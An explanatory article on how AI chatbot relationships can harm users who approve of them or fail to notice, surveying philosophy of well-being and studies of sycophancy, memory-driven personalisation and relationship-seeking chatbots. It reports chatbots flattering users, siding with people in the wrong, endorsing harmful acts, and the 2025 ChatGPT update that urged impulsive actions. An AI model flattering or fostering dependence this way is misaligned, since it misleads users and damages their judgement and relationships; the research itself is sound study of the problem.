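# Harm That Users Endorse or Cannot See in Their Own Relationship with an AI

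## How can someone be harmed by an AI relationship they are happy with?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known ones, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to write a fitting continuation of what a person types. People use chatbots for work, homework and personal matters, and some return to the same one day after day for advice, support or company. Such repeated personal use is an AI relationship, whether or not the user would call it one.

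An AI relationship can do a person good, but it can also leave them worse off without making them unhappy with it, in two ways that often overlap. An unperceived harm is a loss that the user does not notice or does not trace to the AI. For example, a man asks a chatbot about each quarrel with his brother, and it tells him each time that he was right. The brothers drift apart, and he blames his brother's temper. An endorsed harm is a loss from something the user approves of and wants to continue. For example, a woman stays up past 1 a.m. most nights telling a chatbot about her day. She knows the talks leave her short of sleep, but she would not give them up.

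Whether the lost sleep amounts to a harm depends on how the woman would otherwise be doing. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) speak of harm when the user, or someone else, ends up worse off overall than without the companion, or than with a more responsibly designed one. If the talks are getting the woman through a divorce, the tiredness may be worth it. A lonely user may be better off with a companion that acts jealous whenever she sees friends than with none, but still worse off than with a better-designed one. Knox and colleagues say that merely failing to benefit someone is not a harm, but the line between a harm and a missed benefit is hard to draw once the standard is a better product.

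### How a chatbot comes to fit one person

The same chatbot behaves differently for different people because the text it works from differs. With each new message, the model also receives the earlier ones in the conversation, so its replies reflect what the user has already said. Users can also write custom instructions, which are standing notes about themselves and the kind of answers they want. Memory carries material from one conversation into the next. None of this retrains the model for the individual.

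Memory has changed the most. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a product announcement from June 2026, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which the system mostly wrote when given a clear cue such as "remember that". In April 2025 the company added a background process that reviews past chats and builds a picture of the user without being asked, and the 2026 release built the whole memory system on that process. Depending on plan and region, memory can also draw on files and on connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a summary, but according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary omits things, and the sources shown under a reply may not include every factor behind it.

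Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that personalisation of this sort leads people to experience repeated exchanges with a chatbot as a relationship. The chatbot's memory of the user's history gives the relationship continuity and makes the chatbot hard to replace. They also point out that the usual methods for making AI do what people want assume those wants are already fixed. In a long relationship the chatbot influences what the user wants, so the user's approval of the relationship is partly a product of it. Human friendships also change what people want, and nobody takes that as proof of harm. But this influence does mean that a user's happiness with the relationship is not independent evidence that it is good for them.

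### Why training rewards answers people like

A company first trains a model on text and then adjusts it with human judgements. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the common method. The company collects people's preferences between answers and trains a second model, the preference model, to predict them. It then trains the first model further, using the preference model's scores as the reward, so that the first model gives high-scoring kinds of answer more often. Companies now use other material too, but human feedback is still central. Most of that feedback records what people like in the moment, which may differ from what is in their long-term interests.

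One known result is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. For example, someone drafts a furious email to a colleague and asks whether it is fair, and the chatbot wrongly calls it measured and brave. If the email were fair, saying so would not be sycophantic.

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the new version before release had seemed to like it, but it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

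People do not always prefer flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers. The more agreeable answer won more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, but ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference was also for agreement with claims that deserved it. However, when a user had made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, which is directly relevant to personal advice, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In a collection from annotators in five countries, the margin for such claims was slightly negative.

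Models can also learn to flatter without any human votes, because companies use language models to judge other models' answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness guide included an instruction to reward answers that "validate their views". They then trained a small model with 20 such guides and with 20 opposite ones. Unwarranted agreement was about three points higher with the first set. The researchers had picked values likely to produce the effect, so the result shows that flattery can arise this way but gives little indication of how often it does at companies.

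### Four situations

An imagined retired teacher talks to a chatbot every evening and has stopped going to her choir, and her daughter is worried. Several quite different things could be true about her situation.

The teacher may see the harm. She misses the choir, blames the chatbot and perhaps carries on anyway, like the smoker Knox and colleagues mention, who wants a cigarette now but also wants to stop smoking. Or she may not see it, because her mood has sunk since the autumn and she puts that down to the weather. She may also know that the chatbot took the choir's place but think she is better off, when she is actually worse off. Or her daughter may be wrong and there may be no harm, because the choir had bored her for years and the evenings suit her.

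Unless the teacher complains, the daughter will find it hard to tell which of these cases she is seeing. If the teacher has missed the cause of her low mood, the two of them disagree about a fact, and a month without the chatbot might help settle it. If she has considered the loss and accepts it, they disagree about what is worth having, and a month's trial may change nothing. The daughter may also be mistaken. More evidence can make that less likely, but neither her worry nor her mother's attachment to the chatbot rules it out.

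People may also notice nothing wrong at first and recognize the harm later. Sharma and colleagues found conversations with Claude in which users had sent messages the chatbot drafted for them and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". This evidence misses people who never notice a loss, because they make no such remarks.

How researchers define harm determines which of these people they can identify. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, covers only harms that users can identify themselves and feel bad about, which would include only the teacher who misses her choir. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, count emotional harm whether or not the person recognises it, on the grounds that feelings direct attention. If months of conversation change what a person feels, they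 also change what she notices and wants, so she does not feel the absence of things she has stopped caring about. This is a plausible account of how someone could fail to notice a loss, but it is an argument rather than a finding. It also fits about equally well if the woman has lost nothing and her tastes have simply changed.

### What it means to be worse off

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being, or what makes a life good for the person living it, into three families (see the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*). Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, and desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people even if they bring no pleasure and nobody wants them. In ordinary life, pleasure, satisfied desires and objective goods mostly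 occur together. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a chain in which good character helps people reach worthwhile goals, which satisfies them and makes them happy. In an AI relationship, however, a person can have some of these without the others.

| What happens to the user | Pleasure | Satisfied desires | Objective goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evenings are pleasant, but the next few years are sadder than they would have been | Harm, if the sadness outweighs the pleasure | Harm, if the user cares more about those years | Harm, if happiness is on the list |
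| The user keeps opening the app and no longer enjoys it | Harm, if the time would have gone more pleasantly | Depends on which desires count | Harm, if it crowds out goods on the list |
| A flattering false belief never causes any pain | No harm | Harm, if the user wants the truth | Harm, if knowledge is on the list |
| Friendships lapse, with no loss of pleasure, and the user does not want them back | No harm | No harm, if the user understands the choice | Harm, if friendship is on the list |

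Hedonism can account for more endorsed harms than its reputation suggests. A user can misjudge her own pleasure over time, and she cannot experience the year she would have had without the relationship, so she may not notice that it has left her worse off. Hedonism leaves out only losses that never affect anyone's experience.

Desire theories differ over which desires count toward well-being. Derek Parfit imagined an addict who wakes every morning with a strong craving for a drug that gives no pleasure, and who satisfies it from a free and unlimited supply. If every satisfied desire adds to well-being, the addict's life improves daily. Most people find that absurd, so some theorists give priority to a person's wishes about her life as a whole. On their view, an addict who would rather not be one is worse off. Others count what a person would want if she knew the facts. Their standard case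 is an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to stay because he has no conception of life outside it. His choice resembles what philosophers call an adaptive preference, one produced by limited circumstances. Even this version has a limit that matters for worried relatives, because on the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, a thing benefits a person only if she actually wants it. Friends whom the teacher would want if she were better informed, but does not want now, would not yet benefit her.

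An objective list theory of well-being allows for the most harms of this kind. Knox and colleagues use something close to such a list. Their basic harms include deception, poorer human relationships and less contact with the physical world, as well as lower emotional well-being. Critics usually object that such lists are elitist, because somebody has to decide what goes on them. One reply is a mixed theory, in which friendship benefits only people who also enjoy or want it. Another is to put autonomy on the list, so that overruling the user counts as a harm to her too.

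The theories disagree about Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives a person any experiences she likes, such as writing a great poem or being loved, without her remembering that she plugged in. A hedonist has to say that life inside could be the best available. A desire theorist will say it is bad for people who want to write the poem and good for the few who want only the feeling of writing it. On an objective list theory that includes real achievement and real friendship, everyone inside has lost something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants in one experiment declined to plug in. Many philosophers took such reactions to refute hedonism.

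Other experiments undercut that conclusion. When Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in the machine, far fewer chose reality, only 13% in one version. People seem to favour whatever life they believe they are living. The same bias may affect both sides of an argument about a chatbot, including the user who can't imagine giving it up and the daughter who would never consider using one.

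Shelly Kagan's example of a deceived businessman is closer to everyday life. The businessman is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all pretending for their own gain. Another man could have the same experiences and be right about his family and colleagues. If the deceived man's life is worse, he suffers a harm that nothing he ever feels will reveal. Hedonists reply that moral reactions are distorting the judgement that his life is worse, and the dispute remains open. Settling it would not tell the daughter what to do, because someone can hold that friendship is good for her mother and still deny that anybody may interfere. Whether anybody may interfere is a question about paternalism.

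### A product no two people share

When a car model has weak brakes, every owner has the same fault, so other owners can learn of it from one accident, an engineer can test any car of that model, and a recall can fix them all. Very little of this applies to a personalised chatbot, which Cha describes as having a family of behaviours rather than a single stable one. Cha also points out that safety tests often run on a system with no memory of any user.

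In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured how a user's history affects a model's advice, which such tests can miss. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking about 90 questions each. They then asked several models for personal advice on a fixed set of stories, with and without a student's history attached. Adding a memory profile of the student increased overly agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

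Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test on 14 models, with invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised unwarranted agreement in every model, by between 0.3 and 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Without any profile, the models wrongly agreed in 34% of cases where the user's way of talking suggested they were closed to disagreement, and in 14% where it suggested they were open to it. These models are no longer the newest, and a benchmark of invented users cannot measure how often this happens in real use, but the results show why one customer's good experience is poor evidence about another's.

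The user is also usually the only person who reads the exchange. The teacher's daughter could type the same question into her own account and get a different answer. If her mother sends her a link to a ChatGPT conversation, the link leaves out the list of remembered material that shaped the replies. The company holds far more data, but it does not see the user's life outside the chat. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations using software that kept the raw text hidden from the researchers. They looked for disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk was distortion of beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The study mostly measured risk rather than actual harm, because a single transcript seldom shows what the user values or did after the conversation.

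## Can users tell when a chatbot is flattering them?

Outsiders seldom read the conversation, so noticing flattery is mostly up to the user. The man in the earlier example, whose chatbot tells him after each quarrel with his brother that he was right, may know that chatbots flatter people and still not recognise last night's answer as flattery. If he does recognise it, he may not realise that it has made him surer of himself and less inclined to apologise. Many users know that chatbots tend to flatter, but the evidence on whether they can spot it in a particular answer is mixed, and knowing about it does not seem to protect their judgement much.

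### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, put thousands of personal questions and statements to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. They counted how often each model explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out answers that took no clear position. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human advisers, mostly Reddit commenters with a few professional columnists, approved 39% of the time. Another 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Voters had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51%. The models also approved 47% of the time when users described deceit, lawbreaking, self-harm and other potentially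 harmful acts.

The study's best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure appears to be in percentage points, since the gap was 48 points on the ordinary requests and 51 on the forum posts. If so, the models affirmed users' actions in about 87% of the ordinary requests.

Popular Reddit comments may be harsher than what a friend would say, although the forum result held when the team used paid online raters instead. The counting method also affects the comparison between models and people. An appendix to the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports explicit approval of the ordinary requests as a share of all answers, including noncommittal ones. On that measure, two of the models approved less often than people did. The tests ran between March and August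 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

### What the flattery changed

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum, on the side that voters had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the voters. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed that a human or an AI had written it. In the third, people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat their actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

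The table shows how far people who received approval differed from people who received disapproval, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
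| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who received approval were about 25% more convinced that they had been right, about 10% less willing to make amends, and 13% more likely to say they would come back. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote letters to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

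The experiments had no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of each difference may come from the criticism in one group rather than the flattery in the other. In the live chat, nobody independently judged who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right. The imagined conflicts came with a verdict, but participants had no personal stake in them. All three experiments measured intentions straight after one exchange, so they don't show what happens over weeks. The approving chatbot was realistic, though, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 approved at similar rates when the team gave them the same conversations without special instructions.

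### Did participants notice?

Stanford University's press release *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants called the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AIs objective at the same rate, and concludes that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. If that is right, a user's belief that the advice was fair is very weak evidence that it was.

The finding probably rests on a thin analysis in the 2025 preprint. Participants had written a few sentences about their impressions, and the researchers used a language model to find remarks that the AI was objective or unbiased. Such remarks appeared in 7% of the responses from people who received approval and 8% of the others. More than nine in ten people in each group did not mention the subject, and Cheng and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory. In the live chat, the researchers had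 also made both chatbots one-sided, so a perceptive participant had no reason to call the critical one more objective.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, participants discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their view, one instructed to question it, or one with no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The later experiments added abortion, immigration and healthcare, and used newer models. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot ended up with more extreme and more certain opinions. They regarded that chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased,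 although the researchers had instructed both chatbots to take a side.

Users can also give similar ratings to chatbots that differ greatly in reliability. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), about 400 people either discussed policy questions with a chatbot or got its feedback on emails they had written. Each person used one of four versions of the same model. One was instructed to put accuracy first, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable, while the fourth had no special instructions. In a separate test, the researchers repeatedly challenged the versions' answers to factual questions. Accuracy was 82% for the accuracy-first version, 60% for the ordinary one and 9% for the strongly agreeable one. Yet participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and their ratings of the ordinary and strongly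 agreeable versions did not differ significantly.

Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version in each task, so they could have missed small differences. Participants may also have had little chance to catch the agreeable version in an error during the conversations. It is unclear whether anyone was left much worse off, because the finished emails were about equally good across versions and people changed their opinions about equally often.

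In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo and colleagues (2025) asked beginners to debug machine-learning systems with a chatbot's help. Those with a highly sycophantic chatbot did poorly because it reinforced their misconceptions and they relied on it too much. Most users said they had not noticed the sycophancy.

People are better at noticing flattery when someone asks them to look for it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote replies at five levels of validation and had people rate how sycophantic each one seemed using a six-item questionnaire. Ratings rose with the level of validation. Trust rose too at first, but fell when the validation became excessive. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) also used participants' impressions to help confirm that its sycophantic and neutral chatbots behaved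 as designed. But a questionnaire about sycophancy directs attention to the chatbot, whereas someone upset about a quarrel is thinking about the quarrel, which may explain much of the gap between these results and the others.

### Why agreement looks like accuracy

Treating agreement as evidence is often reasonable. Suppose the man is 70% sure that he was right about the quarrel, and he asks a friend who judges such things correctly four times in five. If the friend agrees with him, his confidence should rise to about 90%, because the friend would agree in 80% of cases where he was right and in only 20% of cases where he was wrong. Now suppose he asks a chatbot that agrees nine times in ten whoever was at fault. Its agreement is not evidence that he was right, so he should stay at 70%. If he treats the chatbot like the friend, he will end up at about 90% anyway. To distinguish the chatbot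 from the friend, he would need to know how often the chatbot agrees with people who are in the wrong.

He is also unlikely to suspect his own view of the quarrel. The psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues call people's tendency to see bias in others more readily than in themselves the "bias blind spot". On Pronin's account, people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by introspection, which mostly fails to reveal bias. The man remembers thinking hard about the quarrel, so his verdict seems to him to follow from the facts. An adviser who agrees with him then seems objective, and one who disagrees seems biased. The ratings that Rathje and colleagues collected fit this explanation, but people might also call a chatbot unbiased simply because they enjoyed talking to it. Sycophantic chatbots also led participants to rate themselves further above average on traits such as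 intelligence and empathy, which is unlikely to have made them more suspicious of their own judgement.

Many people also expect a machine to be impartial. One user quoted in The Star's *Seeking a sounding board beware the eager to please chatbot* (2026) trusted a chatbot's answers as "based on analysis and data, not human emotions". In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that the more objective the adviser seemed to participants, the more its flattery raised their conviction and reduced their willingness to make amends. The style of the answers encourages this impression. In an example from Stanford's release, a user asked about having pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called the behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship, but never wrote that the user was right.

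Above all, the user never sees the answer a franker adviser would have given. An answer can mislead by what it omits even when everything in it is true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, demonstrated this by asking people to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. The rule was that the numbers were even, but someone might guess that each number is two higher than the last. A chatbot that goes along with the guess will offer 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules, and will never offer 4, 16, 2, which would show that the guess is too narrow. The user assumes the examples come from the real rule, when the chatbot has drawn them from the user's own guess, and so grows more confident without getting closer to the truth.

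In this experiment, an ordinary chatbot had the same effect as one explicitly instructed to confirm the user's guess. Only 5.9% of people who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule, against 29.5% of those who saw randomly chosen examples. Careful reasoning does not solve the problem if the reasoner is wrong about where the examples come from. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief by consulting a sycophantic chatbot.

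When a chatbot leaves something out of its answer about a quarrel, it is usually the other person's side. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, the approving chatbot brought up the other person's perspective in fewer than a tenth of its messages, far less often than the disapproving one. Rathje and colleagues separated praise from information and found that people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, but that the one-sided choice of facts made their opinions more extreme. A user who has learned to ignore compliments could therefore still fail to notice the selection of facts that changes their mind.

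### Knowing about flattery without resisting it

Dan Jurafsky, senior author on the *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues, says in Stanford's release that users know models flatter them but do not know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. The experiments measured changes in people's judgement, not their awareness of those changes, so his claim that users are unaware of the effect is partly an inference. But other results suggest that scepticism offers little protection. Participants trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they believed that an AI, rather than a person, had written it, yet it influenced their view of the conflict just as much.

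*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a more direct test, with 2,610 people. Some saw a label saying only that they were talking to an AI, and it made no detectable difference. Others saw a warning about sycophancy, and one version also warned about its effects on relationships and well-being. The sycophancy warnings changed how people saw the chatbot and reduced their dependence on it, but the chatbot still swayed them just as much. This may be because a warning about flattery doesn't give people the other side of the story.

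Users who miss the flattery are not always harmed by it, however. In the experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary model used measurably sycophantic language, yet people who consulted it made more accurate choices on average where a correct answer existed. Their choices also became more alike, whereas flattery might have pushed each person further towards their own first idea. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect. According to the paper, the results may differ for matters closer to people's identity, which could well include a family quarrel. Still, a relative who reads a gushing transcript and concludes that the advice was bad may be wrong.

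### Users who catch it and users who want it

Some users notice the flattery on their own. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 words related to flattery and agreement, and collected about 144,000 posts and comments by some 54,000 people from the second half of 2025. Some users had recognised stock praise for ordinary questions. Others tested the chatbot, including one who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up and found that it backed every idea he or she proposed with weak business logic. Users also put the same question to Claude or Gemini, posed as somebody else, or noticed that the chatbot reversed itself when they changed the wording. Many found the flattery irritating, and some worked around it by giving the chatbot a different persona or changing the tone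 of their requests.

The better of these methods work because they produce the answer the user would otherwise never have seen. The study cannot show how common such users are, because a search for words about flattery finds people who already talk about it. No one checked whether the posters were right, either. A chatbot that contradicts itself may just be making mistakes, and some of the ideas it praised may have been good.

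Noshin and colleagues also found users on the same forum who wanted affirmation. People dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought out agreeable answers for emotional support, and the researchers argue that removing sycophancy altogether may therefore be a mistake. Someone who asks for comfort and gets it has not misunderstood anything and may be better off. But a woman who wants comfort might still not notice that the same conversations have changed her opinion of her husband.

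Little is known about what separates these people from users who notice nothing. Purpose seems to matter, since agreement that annoys someone who wants a business plan checked may be welcome to someone who is lonely. Knowledge of the subject also seems to help. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, participants read AI answers about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. Those who had come across the system before were less affected by both slanted information and flattery. Those who held the "machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are more objective than humans, were more affected by the slanted information.

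General attitudes to AI are a poorer guide to who is susceptible. Prior trust in AI made people less susceptible to slanted information in the voting study, whereas a positive attitude to AI made flattery more effective in one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Knowledge of the subject is also harder to get in personal matters. The man can test his chatbot on a business plan he knows is bad, but he would need his brother's account to test its verdict on the quarrel.

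## Does the user notice after weeks of use?

The experiments on single conversations don't show what happens when someone keeps using a chatbot. Over time, the man who asks a chatbot about his brother may see its advice turn out badly, or tire of hearing that he was right. But a small change spread over weeks is also easy to miss, because nothing goes wrong at any one moment. Two research programmes followed people for three or four weeks, and both found differences that the participants could hardly have detected in themselves.

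### Three weeks of affirmation

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five studies by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, with a total of 3,075 participants. People in the first study wanted understanding and recognition from friends and family much more than from an AI. Yet in the second, a sycophantic chatbot gave people more of both than a neutral one did. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people in the third study expected it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough.

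The longest study followed 1,364 adults in the United States for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged the user's views, or no chatbot at all. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters that the researchers chose because approval might do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o, and participants did not know which version they had.

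People in the sycophantic group still preferred to ask friends and family for advice rather than the chatbot, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale than the neutral group's. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent about as much time with other people. Both differences are small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the sycophantic group was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group, where 50% would mean no difference.

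Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about two fifths of the drop in satisfaction. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself, because the researchers could randomly assign chatbots but not feelings of being understood. They also checked whether flattery had instead turned people against those they had quarrelled with. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not increase blame, though 12 conversations might.

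Judging by their own experience, participants would have had little reason to complain. The sycophantic group felt better after their conversations than the neutral group did and found them more helpful. In the last study, 500 people briefly tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, which had left other users slightly less satisfied with their social lives. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

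### What no single participant could report

A woman in the sycophantic group might rate her social life at 5.5. She cannot know that she would have rated it 5.7 after three weeks with the neutral chatbot, because she never used it. Comparing her rating with last month's would not tell her either, since a holiday, a cold or a quarrel could also have changed it.

Researchers can estimate the missing number because participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot. The two groups should have been alike at the start in age, temperament, friendships and everything else, apart from chance differences that tend to be smaller in larger groups. The neutral group's average is therefore an estimate of how the sycophantic group would have fared with the neutral chatbot. By comparing the two groups' averages, researchers can detect a loss that no participant could have reported.

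An average drop of 0.19 points does not show who lost points, however. Everyone could have lost about a fifth of a point, or one person in five could have lost a whole point and the rest nothing. Some people may have gained while others lost more. So a user who hears about the result and says her own friendships are fine may well be right.

These figures still come from people's ratings of their own lives, but comparing groups removes the errors that both groups share. If everyone overstated their satisfaction by half a point, the true averages would be 5.01 and 5.20, and the difference would still be 0.19. Random assignment also spreads cheerful people, careless people and people with poor memories across the groups, so they have little effect on the difference. Participants didn't know which version they had, so they could not adjust their answers to fit what they thought flattery should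 do.

The comparison does not remove errors that the chatbot itself causes. If three weeks of flattery made people stricter raters, their scores would fall even if they enjoyed time with friends as much as before. The opposite error is also possible, since someone who no longer misses her lapsed friendships may report complete satisfaction with the few she has left.

### When liking and wanting separate

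A user should be able to notice whether she still enjoys the conversations. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a person can want something without liking it, as Parfit's addict craves a drug that gives him no pleasure. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether liking and wanting also separate when people use chatbots that try to form a relationship with them.

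They needed a way to set how strongly a chatbot did this. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms in a series of layers. The researchers used thousands of paired replies, one friendly and one distant, to train another list, called a steering vector, that they could add to the model's own numbers at one layer. Adding the vector made the model joke, express feelings and show an interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and cold. They could adjust the strength by multiplying the vector by a number between −1 and +1. Written instructions can also make a chatbot friendlier, but a user can undo them by asking it to behave differently. In simulated tests, strong steering withstood such requests much better.

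In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics and half debated government policy. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and took another survey about a month later.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by about three points and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen by a similar amount. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations, which the researchers call separation distress, grew in every group, and grew faster with more relationship-seeking versions. Most of the increase came in the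 last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be ordinary sadness at saying goodbye. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

For 23.0% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues regard this as a sign that dependency is forming, but it was also common among users of the cold versions. They estimate that relationship-seeking produced one extra case for every 23 users, or one for every 11 when conversations were also emotional. Even in those cases, the evidence is sadness at parting and lower ratings, which falls far short of clinical addiction.

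To check the ratings against behaviour, the researchers let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The roughly 44% who did had reported far more separation distress than the others, which suggests that the ratings had some validity. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, although people were not randomly assigned to the two trials. The goodbyes are weaker evidence about the effect of friendliness, because they were fairly common even with the coldest version, and rates did not differ clearly overall between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions.

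People who used a relationship-seeking chatbot for four weeks showed no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health compared with people who used a relationship-avoiding one. People felt better right after talking to the friendlier versions, but this effect shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the policy debates had improved people's emotional health somewhat, while the emotional conversations had left it about the same as it would have been without them. If so, someone who talked about her feelings every day would have missed an improvement without noticing any decline. At the end, 93.2% of participants said they had enjoyed the study.

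The two programmes' findings differ on one point. Participants in the British trial felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, whereas those with the sycophantic chatbot in the American study felt slightly more understood. The studies used different chatbots and questions, and nobody has tested which pattern is more typical of everyday use.

### Taking the chatbot away

People who join a study to talk to an unfamiliar chatbot may differ from people who have relied on one for years. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty services.

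Loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after people were free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group had also seen more people in person, but their hours worked had not changed significantly. The effect was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer.

More than 80% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only about 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Without ChatGPT, some participants asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues. Losing this contact would be especially hard to notice, because someone who gets a recipe from a chatbot has no reason to connect that with feeling lonely.

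When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of the replies described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a change for the worse or a mixed one. A break seems to have helped some users notice the difference. Those who saw no change may have missed a small one, but they may equally have been right.

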